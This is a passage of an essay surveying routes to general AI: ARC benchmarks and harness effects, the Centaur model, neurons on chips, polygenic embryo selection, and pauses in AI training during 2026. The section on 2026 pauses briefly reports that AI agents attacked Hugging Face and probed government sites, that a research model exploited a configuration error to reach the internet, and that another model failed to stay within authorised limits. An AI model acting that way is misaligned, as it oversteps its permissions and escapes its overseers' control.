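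At first, making networks larger barely raised ARC scores. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said the ARC-AGI-1 score took four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. Scores then rose sharply with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering and had also trained on the public ARC puzzles. The version of o3 that scored 87.5 per cent used 172 times as much computing as a lower-compute version. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no developer added a special module for objects or for other people's goals.

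Building core knowledge in by hand has had more modest results. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, guided by hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, whereas the winner of the 2025 contest spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Combining AlexNot with that winner's neural network gave 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. The hand-built knowledge is very cheap to use and somewhat improves a small network's score, but the largest models score about three times as high without it.

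Some of the models' progress on the first two tests may come from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours while reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the colours or name the test. The foundation concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train it on the solutions, so that it has much less to work out during the test.

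Practice is a less convincing explanation for ARC-AGI-3, because its hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones. Developers could still have trained models on large numbers of invented games. But Astra's behaviour on the test looks much like what Lake and colleagues had asked for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as rules, in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. One note listed, in order, three changes to the lengths of two moving parts. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

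Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated, but he also warned in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The notes are decent evidence that causal models help with unfamiliar tasks, but the model learned to make them through training. The 2017 list therefore seems to describe what a capable learner ends up with better than it explains how to build one.

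### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same trained network, so the 37-point difference is not due to what it knew at the start. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. In Soar's terms, this wipes most of working memory after every decision. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations when they no longer fit in the context window.

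OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn, and as the record grew it could no longer see the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

Thinking longer before each move didn't make up for poor memory. With its reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, far above its best score without the adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness it scored 35.2 per cent at "none" but only 17.5 per cent at "low". This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

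Chollet accepts settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general features that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for the test. The foundation had seen that such harnesses can produce misleading scores. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness's designers had done part of the thinking by building in a strategy that worked well for some games.

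For a comparison with people, the adapter score seems fairer, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, mix the two by setting Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. On the Standard score alone, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, which is still enormous. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt plus small bonuses.

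Neither score is proof of general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it is. The games are short, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Astra keeps what it learns from a game in its notes and conversation, and its network does not change. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints that Astra, despite its perfect score, repeats steps in a loop during long tasks and stops to ask strange questions. Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on one index of programming ability.

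### Centaur

Language models can also imitate human thinking directly. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) collected 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text and trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict what each person chose. They named the resulting model Centaur.

In almost every experiment, Centaur was better than psychologists' specialised models at predicting the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the experiments, such as a cover story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. This comes closer to Newell's ambition of one model for many tasks than any set of separate theories does.

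Critics object that Centaur predicts people's choices without explaining them. Its billions of connection strengths don't show why people chose as they did. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur could behave quite unlike a person outside its training data. In a memory test, it recalled as many as 256 digits, while most people recall about seven.

Binz and colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool for finding explanations. In one experiment, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple theory did not, then used those cases to improve the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This method could help psychologists work out how people decide. Centaur is a less obvious route to AGI, because a model trained to copy people's choices also learns to copy their mistakes.

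## Biotechnology: living neurons on chips and embryo selection

Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists mostly contribute to AGI by giving programmers ideas for better software. Biotechnologists hope to use living neurons as the computer, or to raise the intelligence of future researchers.

### DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected living neurons to a simplified version of *Pong*, the video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The team took some of the neurons from the brains of mouse embryos and grew the others from human stem cells made from a donor's skin cells. Each chip held a single layer of roughly 800,000 to a million cells. The mouse neurons were ready after about ten days and one kind of human neuron after about eighty.

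Electrodes in the chip stimulated the cells and recorded their activity. Eight of them delivered pulses that represented the ball. The position of the active electrode stood for the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, stood for its distance. Activity in one part of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in another part moved it down. The layout was the same for every culture, although the cells had connected differently on each chip.

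Neurons in a dish can't be rewarded with juice, as a monkey can, so the team needed another kind of feedback. It used the *free energy principle*, a theory developed by Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. The theory holds that living systems act in ways that make their sensations more predictable. So when the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same burst of 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

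The team compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Over 399 sessions, the average rally got longer for both mouse and human neurons. It did not get longer in any of three control groups:

- chips that contained only the liquid in which cells grow
- living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball
- a simulated paddle driven by random noise

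The human neurons started out worse than most of the controls, so part of their improvement was only catching up, but they finished ahead of all three control groups. The random paddle moved more than any other without hitting the ball more often, so the neurons probably did not improve just by moving the paddle more. The improvement was statistically very clear, but the standard of play was low, and the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

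Another 486 sessions tested whether the feedback mattered. Cultures improved over time if they received the usual feedback, but not if a miss led only to silence. They did worst when the ball bounced back after a miss and the game continued, although they still received signals about its position. This is consistent with the free energy principle. Kagan and colleagues mention another possible mechanism, in which the regular burst after a hit stabilises the connections between neurons and the noise after a miss disrupts them.

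The neurons improved within a session, but Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start learning again each time. The researchers suggest that other types of neuron might have better long-term memory.

The paper's description of the cells as intelligent and sentient annoyed many neuroscientists. Thirty of them objected in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense and that other researchers had proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. The original paper defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A sea slug that learns to ignore repeated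 touches would also meet this definition, so meeting it reveals little about how capable the cells are.

The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, objected even to the claim that the neurons were playing *Pong*, because programmers could have displayed the same signals in hundreds of other ways. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding that feedback changed the cells' behaviour. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) described the results as interesting "circuit responses" but unsurprising, because networks in the brain adapt in the same way.

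### The CL1 and brain organoids

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, has sold a device called the CL1 since 2025. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that the CL1 has 59 electrodes and keeps its neurons alive for up to six months. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports about 200,000 neurons, though RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* found that other outlets had reported 800,000.

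The company has connected its neurons to the shooting game *Doom*. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that it has also connected them to a robot dog. In November 2026 the company announced HIVE, which links 15 of its computers so that separate groups of neurons can work on different parts of a problem. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, based on early experiments, HIVE might outperform conventional AI at certain tasks.

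It is hard to tell from such demonstrations how much the neurons contribute. Ordinary software has to convert the game into pulses and the neurons' activity into moves, and a well-trained program could account for much of the performance. Researchers can test this by replacing the neurons with random noise or a simple simulated network, much as ARC Prize replaced the brain-inspired part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

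Some researchers outside the company now work with the CL1. Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln released a preprint in September 2026, which Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* describes. His team used the neurons for *reservoir computing*, in which signals enter a complicated system (the reservoir) and set off patterns of activity that depend on recent inputs. Engineers train only a simple program that reads those patterns. A reservoir doesn't have to be alive. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water to distinguish a spoken "one" from a spoken "zero".

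The Nebraska team found that the CL1 had the short-term memory and complex responses that a reservoir needs. The team also trained the system to play *Mario Kart* in a few minutes, whereas training the neurons themselves could take days. In unpublished follow-up work, the system could still play after training on other tasks. That may one day make living neurons a useful component. But in reservoir computing, the program that reads the neurons' activity does most of the learning, so the quick training is weak evidence that the neurons can learn anything difficult.

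Other laboratories use *brain organoids*, small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Feng Guo's group at Indiana University reported in 2023 that an organoid used as a reservoir could help identify which of eight people was speaking, with about 78 per cent accuracy after training. Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. The organoids did much better when a program chose the training pulses based on past results than when it chose them at random, but they lost the improvement after a 45-minute rest.

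### Size, lifespan and training

Each CL1 contains 200,000 neurons, so matching the number in a human brain would take 430,000 units and cost about $15 billion at the current price. A large technology company could afford that, but the result would be hundreds of thousands of small cultures that could communicate only through electrodes. Each CL1 has about one electrode for every 3,400 neurons. The 120 units in Melbourne and the 20 in Singapore together contain about 28 million neurons, less than half as many as a mouse has.

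Growing one large piece of tissue is no easier, because organoids usually have no working blood vessels. Oxygen reaches only the outer fraction of a millimetre, and cells deeper inside die. Flat cultures avoid this problem but cannot form the layered, three-dimensional wiring of a real brain.

The neurons' short lifespan may be a worse problem. RTVI reports that technicians in Singapore feed the cells every three days, but the neurons still last only about six months, the age at which a baby is just learning to sit up. When a culture dies, its training is lost, because nobody can read out all its connections and reproduce them in another dish. By contrast, a company can copy a trained artificial network onto thousands of chips in minutes.

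Training is also slow and imprecise. Backpropagation calculates a correction for every connection in an artificial network, but researchers have no equivalent for living cells. They can only stimulate many cells at once and hope that useful connections become stronger. Cortical Labs says its neurons need much less energy and training data than conventional AI, but Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark for the energy claim. Even if the neurons need less practice, they have to practise in real time, while an artificial network can play thousands of simulated games at once.

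A living computer is possible, since every human brain is one. But existing devices lack the brain's size, structure, long development and senses. Researchers have also yet to show that adding neurons steadily improves performance, so these devices have no equivalent of the scaling laws for language models. For now, they are more promising for testing drugs and studying how neurons learn than as a route to general intelligence.

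### The best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. If geneticists could predict the intelligence of the child each would become, parents could choose the embryo with the highest prediction. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much difference this might make.

Embryos from the same parents differ genetically as siblings do. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that their predicted IQs would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 15 for the whole population. If someone draws ten values at random from a bell curve, the highest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of ten embryos instead of a random one would therefore gain

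1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points.

Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little. The best of 100 would gain about 19 IQ points and the best of 1,000 about 24.

The assumption of 7.5 points is generous, because it requires a genetic test that accounts for half of the variance in IQ. Siblings have about half as much genetic variance as the population, so the test would predict differences among embryos equal to about a quarter of the population's variance in IQ. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and 15 times the square root of a quarter is 7.5.

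Real tests use a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic differences. If R² is the share of the variation in IQ that a score accounts for, the average gain is

k × 15 × √(R²/2),

where k is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With R² at 4 per cent, the best of five gains about 2.5 points. That is the estimate in Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, who considered five embryos to be typical for one round of IVF.

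Even R² can be misleading if researchers measure it in unrelated people. Suppose a genetic difference is more common in a prosperous region with better schools. It will correlate with test scores even if it has no effect on the brain. But siblings grow up in the same region with the same parents, so the difference will not help predict which of them scores higher. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* gives this as one reason polygenic scores predict less well within families. Polygenic scores developed in people of European ancestry also work considerably worse for everyone else.

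The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used a study of siblings to estimate the limit. The best possible score of the usual kind would account for 14 per cent of the variation in IQ, while the scores available at the time accounted for 4.9 per cent. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had earlier put the limit at 33 per cent or more, based on studies that did not separate family effects in this way. The formula turns these figures into the following average gains:

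| Estimate | R² (per cent) | Best of five (IQ points) | Best of ten (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4 (implied by their result) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| The Infinitesimal's limit | 14 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus Genomics' claim | 19 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50 (implied by their assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 |

In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics, an American company, advertised "14 IQ points" from embryo selection. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the predicted gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have had an average embryo gain half of that. The company tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind of test. It then adjusted the result upwards because the siblings' reasoning test was unreliable, which may be why its figure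 is above The Infinitesimal's limit.

A rival company, Herasight, also offers IQ predictions, according to Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. Herasight's preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that the company's score accounts for 16.4 per cent of the variation in results on a reasoning test. The company also tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. Such scores have clearly improved since 2019. Still, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo in a group had the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

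The watchdog's objection is compatible with a real average gain. Carmi Lab studied height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in families with an average of ten children. Choosing the child with the highest genetic score was better than guessing, but it identified the tallest child in only a quarter of the families.

### From embryos to AI researchers

A small rise in average IQ produces a proportionally larger rise in the number of people with very high scores. In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 1.35 people in a thousand score above 145. If selection raised the average to 107 without changing the spread, 5.7 in a thousand would. Among a million children, that is over 4,000 more than without selection, enough to speed up research noticeably if many of them became scientists.

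Nobody is close to selecting a million embryos. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that only hundreds of children had been born after this kind of screening by 2025, and that it usually costs $50,000 to $200,000. Polygenic screening is legal in the United States, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says doctors should not yet use it on patients. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) recommends that governments consider prohibiting it. A ban in a large country would further reduce the number of future scientists who could benefit. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

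They thought *iterated embryo selection* could do much more. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would then select again and repeat the process, all before anyone was born. Each round might take six months or less. If every round gained 7 points, five rounds would gain 35 points in two and a half years.

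That calculation is optimistic. The embryos would become more alike, so later rounds would produce smaller gains. The technicians would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the children would be less closely related to the couples who raised them, which might put most parents off. Geneticists would also have to apply scores developed in ordinary people to gene combinations that no one has ever had, and could not check the results for many years.

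The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues produced healthy mice from such eggs in 2016. The company Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, but City News Service describes such work as early-stage research.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Surgeons can also put electrodes into a living person's brain, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence listed close links between people and computers as a possible route. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that such implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery can cause bleeding and infection, while a screen and keyboard provide most of the same benefits safely. The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second, and the brain is slow to understand that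 data, so supplying it faster would not help much. An implant also could not easily transfer thoughts between people, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

The best results so far involve restoring lost abilities. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease could converse again using 256 electrodes in his brain. Software translated his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy, at around 32 words a minute, whereas healthy people speak several times faster.

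### How soon biotechnology could matter

A researcher born from an embryo selected in late 2026 would turn 30 in about 2057, ten years after the AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. Iterated selection would take longer. Even if it became possible in 2035, five rounds of selection, a pregnancy and the 30 years after birth would take until about 2068, and the new researchers would still have to solve the remaining problems. More money could pay for more embryos and better genetic scores, but it could not shorten the time the children need to grow up.

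These dates are still well before 2125, the neuroscientists' median estimate for emulating a human brain. If the other routes stalled for several decades, people with greater abilities might find a way forward on any of them. The living-neuron route could in principle succeed sooner, since it doesn't depend on children growing up. But nobody has a method for turning a six-month-old culture into a general mind, so there is little basis for estimating a date.

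## What the routes share and what could stop them together

The table compares the routes as they stood at the end of 2026, with biotechnology's two projects on separate rows.

| Route | What it needs | Best demonstrated result | Main obstacle | Alone or feeding another route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic computation | Enough rules, written or learned | Programs that check mathematical proofs | Supplying common sense | Feeds neural networks |
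| Large neural networks | Chips, electricity, data, money | GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems | Work that calls for judgement, and learning on the job | Alone |
| Evolutionary search | Computing and an automatic score | AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication | The cost of searching without a language model | Depends on neural networks |
| Brain emulation | Brain scans and recordings of living neurons | A model of some of a fly's reflexes | Measuring how living neurons behave | Alone, but far behind |
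| Neuroscience | The brain's methods of learning | Convolutional networks | Telling which features of the brain matter | Feeds neural networks |
| Cognitive science | A theory of the mind's fixed structure | Soar's simulated pilots | Acquiring knowledge without people's help | Feeds neural networks |
| Living neurons | Bigger, longer-lived cultures | Slightly longer rallies in *Pong* | No precise way to train cells | Alone in principle |
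| Embryo selection | Accurate genetic scores | Scores that partly predict differences between siblings | Waiting for the children to grow up | Feeds every route, decades later |

Only three of the eight rows could now lead to AGI without depending on another row: neural networks, emulation and living neurons. Evolutionary search could too if someone found a way to cut the computation it needs by a factor of trillions. Nobody has a plan for reaching AGI with living neurons.

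### Shared inputs and shared tools

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the field's recent success as a way to "turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". His comment appears beside *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. Evolutionary search and emulation also need energy and compute.

The routes also share money and researchers, and they compete for both. Someone who writes software for tracing neurons could probably earn more by training language models. If language models stopped improving, some of those people might move to brain emulation. But a crash that frightened investors away from all AI research would hurt both routes.

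Work on one route also produces tools for others. Neural networks did most of the tracing for the map of the fly's brain. Language models write the mutations in AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in the data centres Google uses for its models. Engineers took the convolutional network from neuroscience, and forty years later a theory of consciousness helped researchers interpret a language model.

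Sharing tools makes the routes less likely to fail together than sharing inputs does. If neural networks never improved again, the tracing software would still work, and AlphaEvolve could keep using its current language models. But a lasting power shortage would stop people from running either at scale.

### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now do some of the research behind their successors, and this could be the most important link between the routes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in the same month, for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the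 four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human intervention.

These figures describe who does the work, not how fast the field moves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one. Epoch AI's index covers the best models from all companies, but its growth rate is a two-year average, which would barely reflect a change that began this summer. So there is good evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic, but nobody has shown a sustained doubling across the industry.

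An AI system that was good at research in general could also help the other routes, for instance by writing better tracing software or finding errors in genetic scores, but it could not make a child grow up faster. It might design a better way to record from living brains, but somebody would still have to build the equipment and do the experiments.

### Hardware and discoveries

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 essay listed four "speed bumps" that might delay AI: an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and people deciding not to build it ("disinclination"). A collapse in investment might also delay AI, now that the leading route costs so much.

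An end to hardware growth would do the most damage to brute-force evolutionary search, which already needs far too much computing. Progress in neural networks would slow but not stop, because companies could still buy more existing chips and improve their methods. Missing measurements hold emulation back more than a lack of computing does, which would lessen the damage to that route. Embryo selection needs little computing. Vernor Vinge likewise thought in 1993 that all the routes to superhuman intelligence he considered, except the biological one, depended largely on better hardware.

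China provides a partial test of how much a chip shortage matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes Chinese developers as short of chips but estimates that they are only six or seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. AI companies elsewhere ran short of memory chips and electrical power in 2026, but their models kept improving. However, these shortages occurred during rapid growth, and a complete halt in chip production would be much worse.

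Easy discoveries could run out in one field and not in another. If psychologists had already found everything simple about memory, that would tell us little about whether neuroscientists could find a better way to record from neurons. But some fields seem to need more effort than before to make the same progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If this happened in every science at once, it would do the most harm to the routes that need new theories, including neuroscience and cognitive science. Emulation needs less theory but still needs better instruments, so it would be affected too. AI systems that do research might make up for some of the lost progress.

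### Collapse and loss of investment

The collapse of society would stop work on every route. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could close the laboratories, chip factories and fertility clinics together, and no choice of routes protects against that. Survivors might still resume the work a century later.

A smaller disaster could delay only some routes. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could delay work on neural networks, evolutionary search and large simulations for years. Biologists could still slice and scan brains and test genetic scores, although they would have to use older computers.

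A collapse in investment would hit neural networks hardest, since the largest training runs keep getting more expensive. Emulation research employs only a few hundred people, and a modest grant can support a laboratory. AI funding also fell in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed, but a small group of researchers kept working on neural networks, which later became the leading route. Another crash might even help the poorer fields by making second-hand chips cheaper.

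At the end of 2026, investors showed little sign of losing interest in the leading companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A record sale can come shortly before a crash, so this is evidence only of investors' interest at the time.

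### Deliberate refusal and the pauses of 2026

People could also stop AGI by deciding not to build it. Companies tried this briefly in 2026, though only to catch up on safety. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to research. The extra monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

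OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable reported that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. The company released GPT-6.2 in November.

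At the end of November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is a long time when American rivals are only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the route as a whole. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20 per cent in six weeks (5^(6/52) ≈ 1.2).

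None of these companies was trying to abandon AGI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down by law instead. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was genuine. The later delay counts somewhat against his view, since it had a real cost. But Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, and a company's own decision to wait is neither predictable nor verifiable.

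One company's restraint also leaves its rivals free to continue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI and Meta in August. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

A national slowdown would go further, and it would slow other countries too. ChinaTalk gives an example: if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months less of recent work to learn from. Limits on computing may also delay this route less than they seem to. If American companies lost half their computing and then resumed fivefold annual growth, they would recover the original level in about five months (log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 years). In *Reacting to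 Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making AI very safe would take many years of slowdown and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

The number of routes a refusal stopped would depend on how governments wrote the rules. A limit on the size of training runs would not affect brain scanning or embryo research. A limit on what machines may do could cover AGI however it was built, including an emulation. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI proposed something closer to the second kind of limit on 30 November. Its proposed cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence would rise as safety methods improved. Such a cap would regulate machines that surpass people and might not prevent AGI. Stopping embryo selection would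 be a separate effort, because its opponents have different reasons and would need different laws.

The events of 2026 are therefore evidence mostly about the largest neural networks. For example, nobody paused work on mapping mouse brains because of what OpenAI's agents did.

### Were the routes ever separate?

All of this assumes that there are several different ways to produce general intelligence. Some researchers think there is essentially one algorithm, and that every method that works will turn out to be a minor variant of it. On this view, the routes looked different only because nobody yet knew which features mattered. Most of the best systems of 2026 are built in the same basic way, as transformers trained on huge amounts of data and then improved by reinforcement learning. When ARC Prize replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer,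 the score hardly changed. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* extends the idea to people, describing their minds as containing "the algorithm for general intelligence", limited by the brain's computing power.

The similarity of today's systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies copy whatever has worked and spend little on alternatives. Their systems would resemble one another even if several other algorithms were possible. The claim is also hard to test, because "essentially" has no fixed meaning. A brain and a language model both learn by changing the strengths of connections, so at that level of description they use variants of one method. In more detail they differ a great deal, and brains probably don't use backpropagation.

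General intelligence may not depend on a single ingredient. The ability to run any program is a sharp threshold for computers, but extremely simple machines can cross it, including one with a single type of instruction. If general intelligence is similar, people could reach it with many designs.

Even if the objection is correct, the routes could still fail for different reasons. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave definitions of computation that looked different but were equivalent. If Turing had given up, Church's definition would still have worked. Similarly, if engineers never discovered the algorithm, people could still copy it by emulating a brain.

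The objection does justify counting some routes together. Neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and the builders of neural networks may all be looking for the same algorithm, and they could all fail if it is too hard for people to find. It can be run, because a human brain runs it on about 20 watts.

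## The argument that every route would have to stall

People have argued since at least 1993 that superhuman intelligence is more likely because there are several possible ways to create it. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) listed four: computers might become that intelligent, large networks of computers and their users might "wake up", people might become closely linked to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He called the number of possibilities "another reason for having confidence" that one of them would work.

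Vinge then pointed out that the first three of his four routes depended on better computer hardware. In the annotated version, published as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth did too, indirectly. The four routes were therefore not independent. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based that forecast on the steady improvement in hardware, not on the number of routes.

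Vinge's later notes mention another weakness that most of the routes share, which is that people might build powerful enough computers but never learn to organise the parts into a mind. He considered this the strongest argument against his forecast. He suggested, half-jokingly, that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then improve the software by the same fixed amount.

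The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a stronger claim in *What is the Singularity?* (2010), which survives in a blog's copy from that year. The institute listed AI, brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain and genetic engineering as "several independent technologies" and said that one success would be enough. It may have meant only that these were different lines of work, since it gave no reason to think that their chances of failure were independent.

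In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon added the psychological claim that people tend to underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many ways. Bostrom restated the basic argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, summarises his point as saying that multiple paths make it more likely "that we will get there somehow". That is hard to dispute, since an extra path can't lower the overall chance of success unless it hinders the others. In The Conversation that same year, Bostrom went further and called human-level machine intelligence "very likely", provided that scientific and technological progress continues.

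### Betting on marbles

Muehlhauser and Salamon took their claim from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The evidence behind it was a betting experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, published as *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). She asked people to choose between bets such as these:

| Bet | Bag | To win | Chance of winning (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 per cent red marbles | Draw one red marble | 50 |
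| B | 10 per cent red marbles | Draw at least one red marble in seven tries | 52 |
| C | 90 per cent red marbles | Draw a red marble seven times in a row | 48 |

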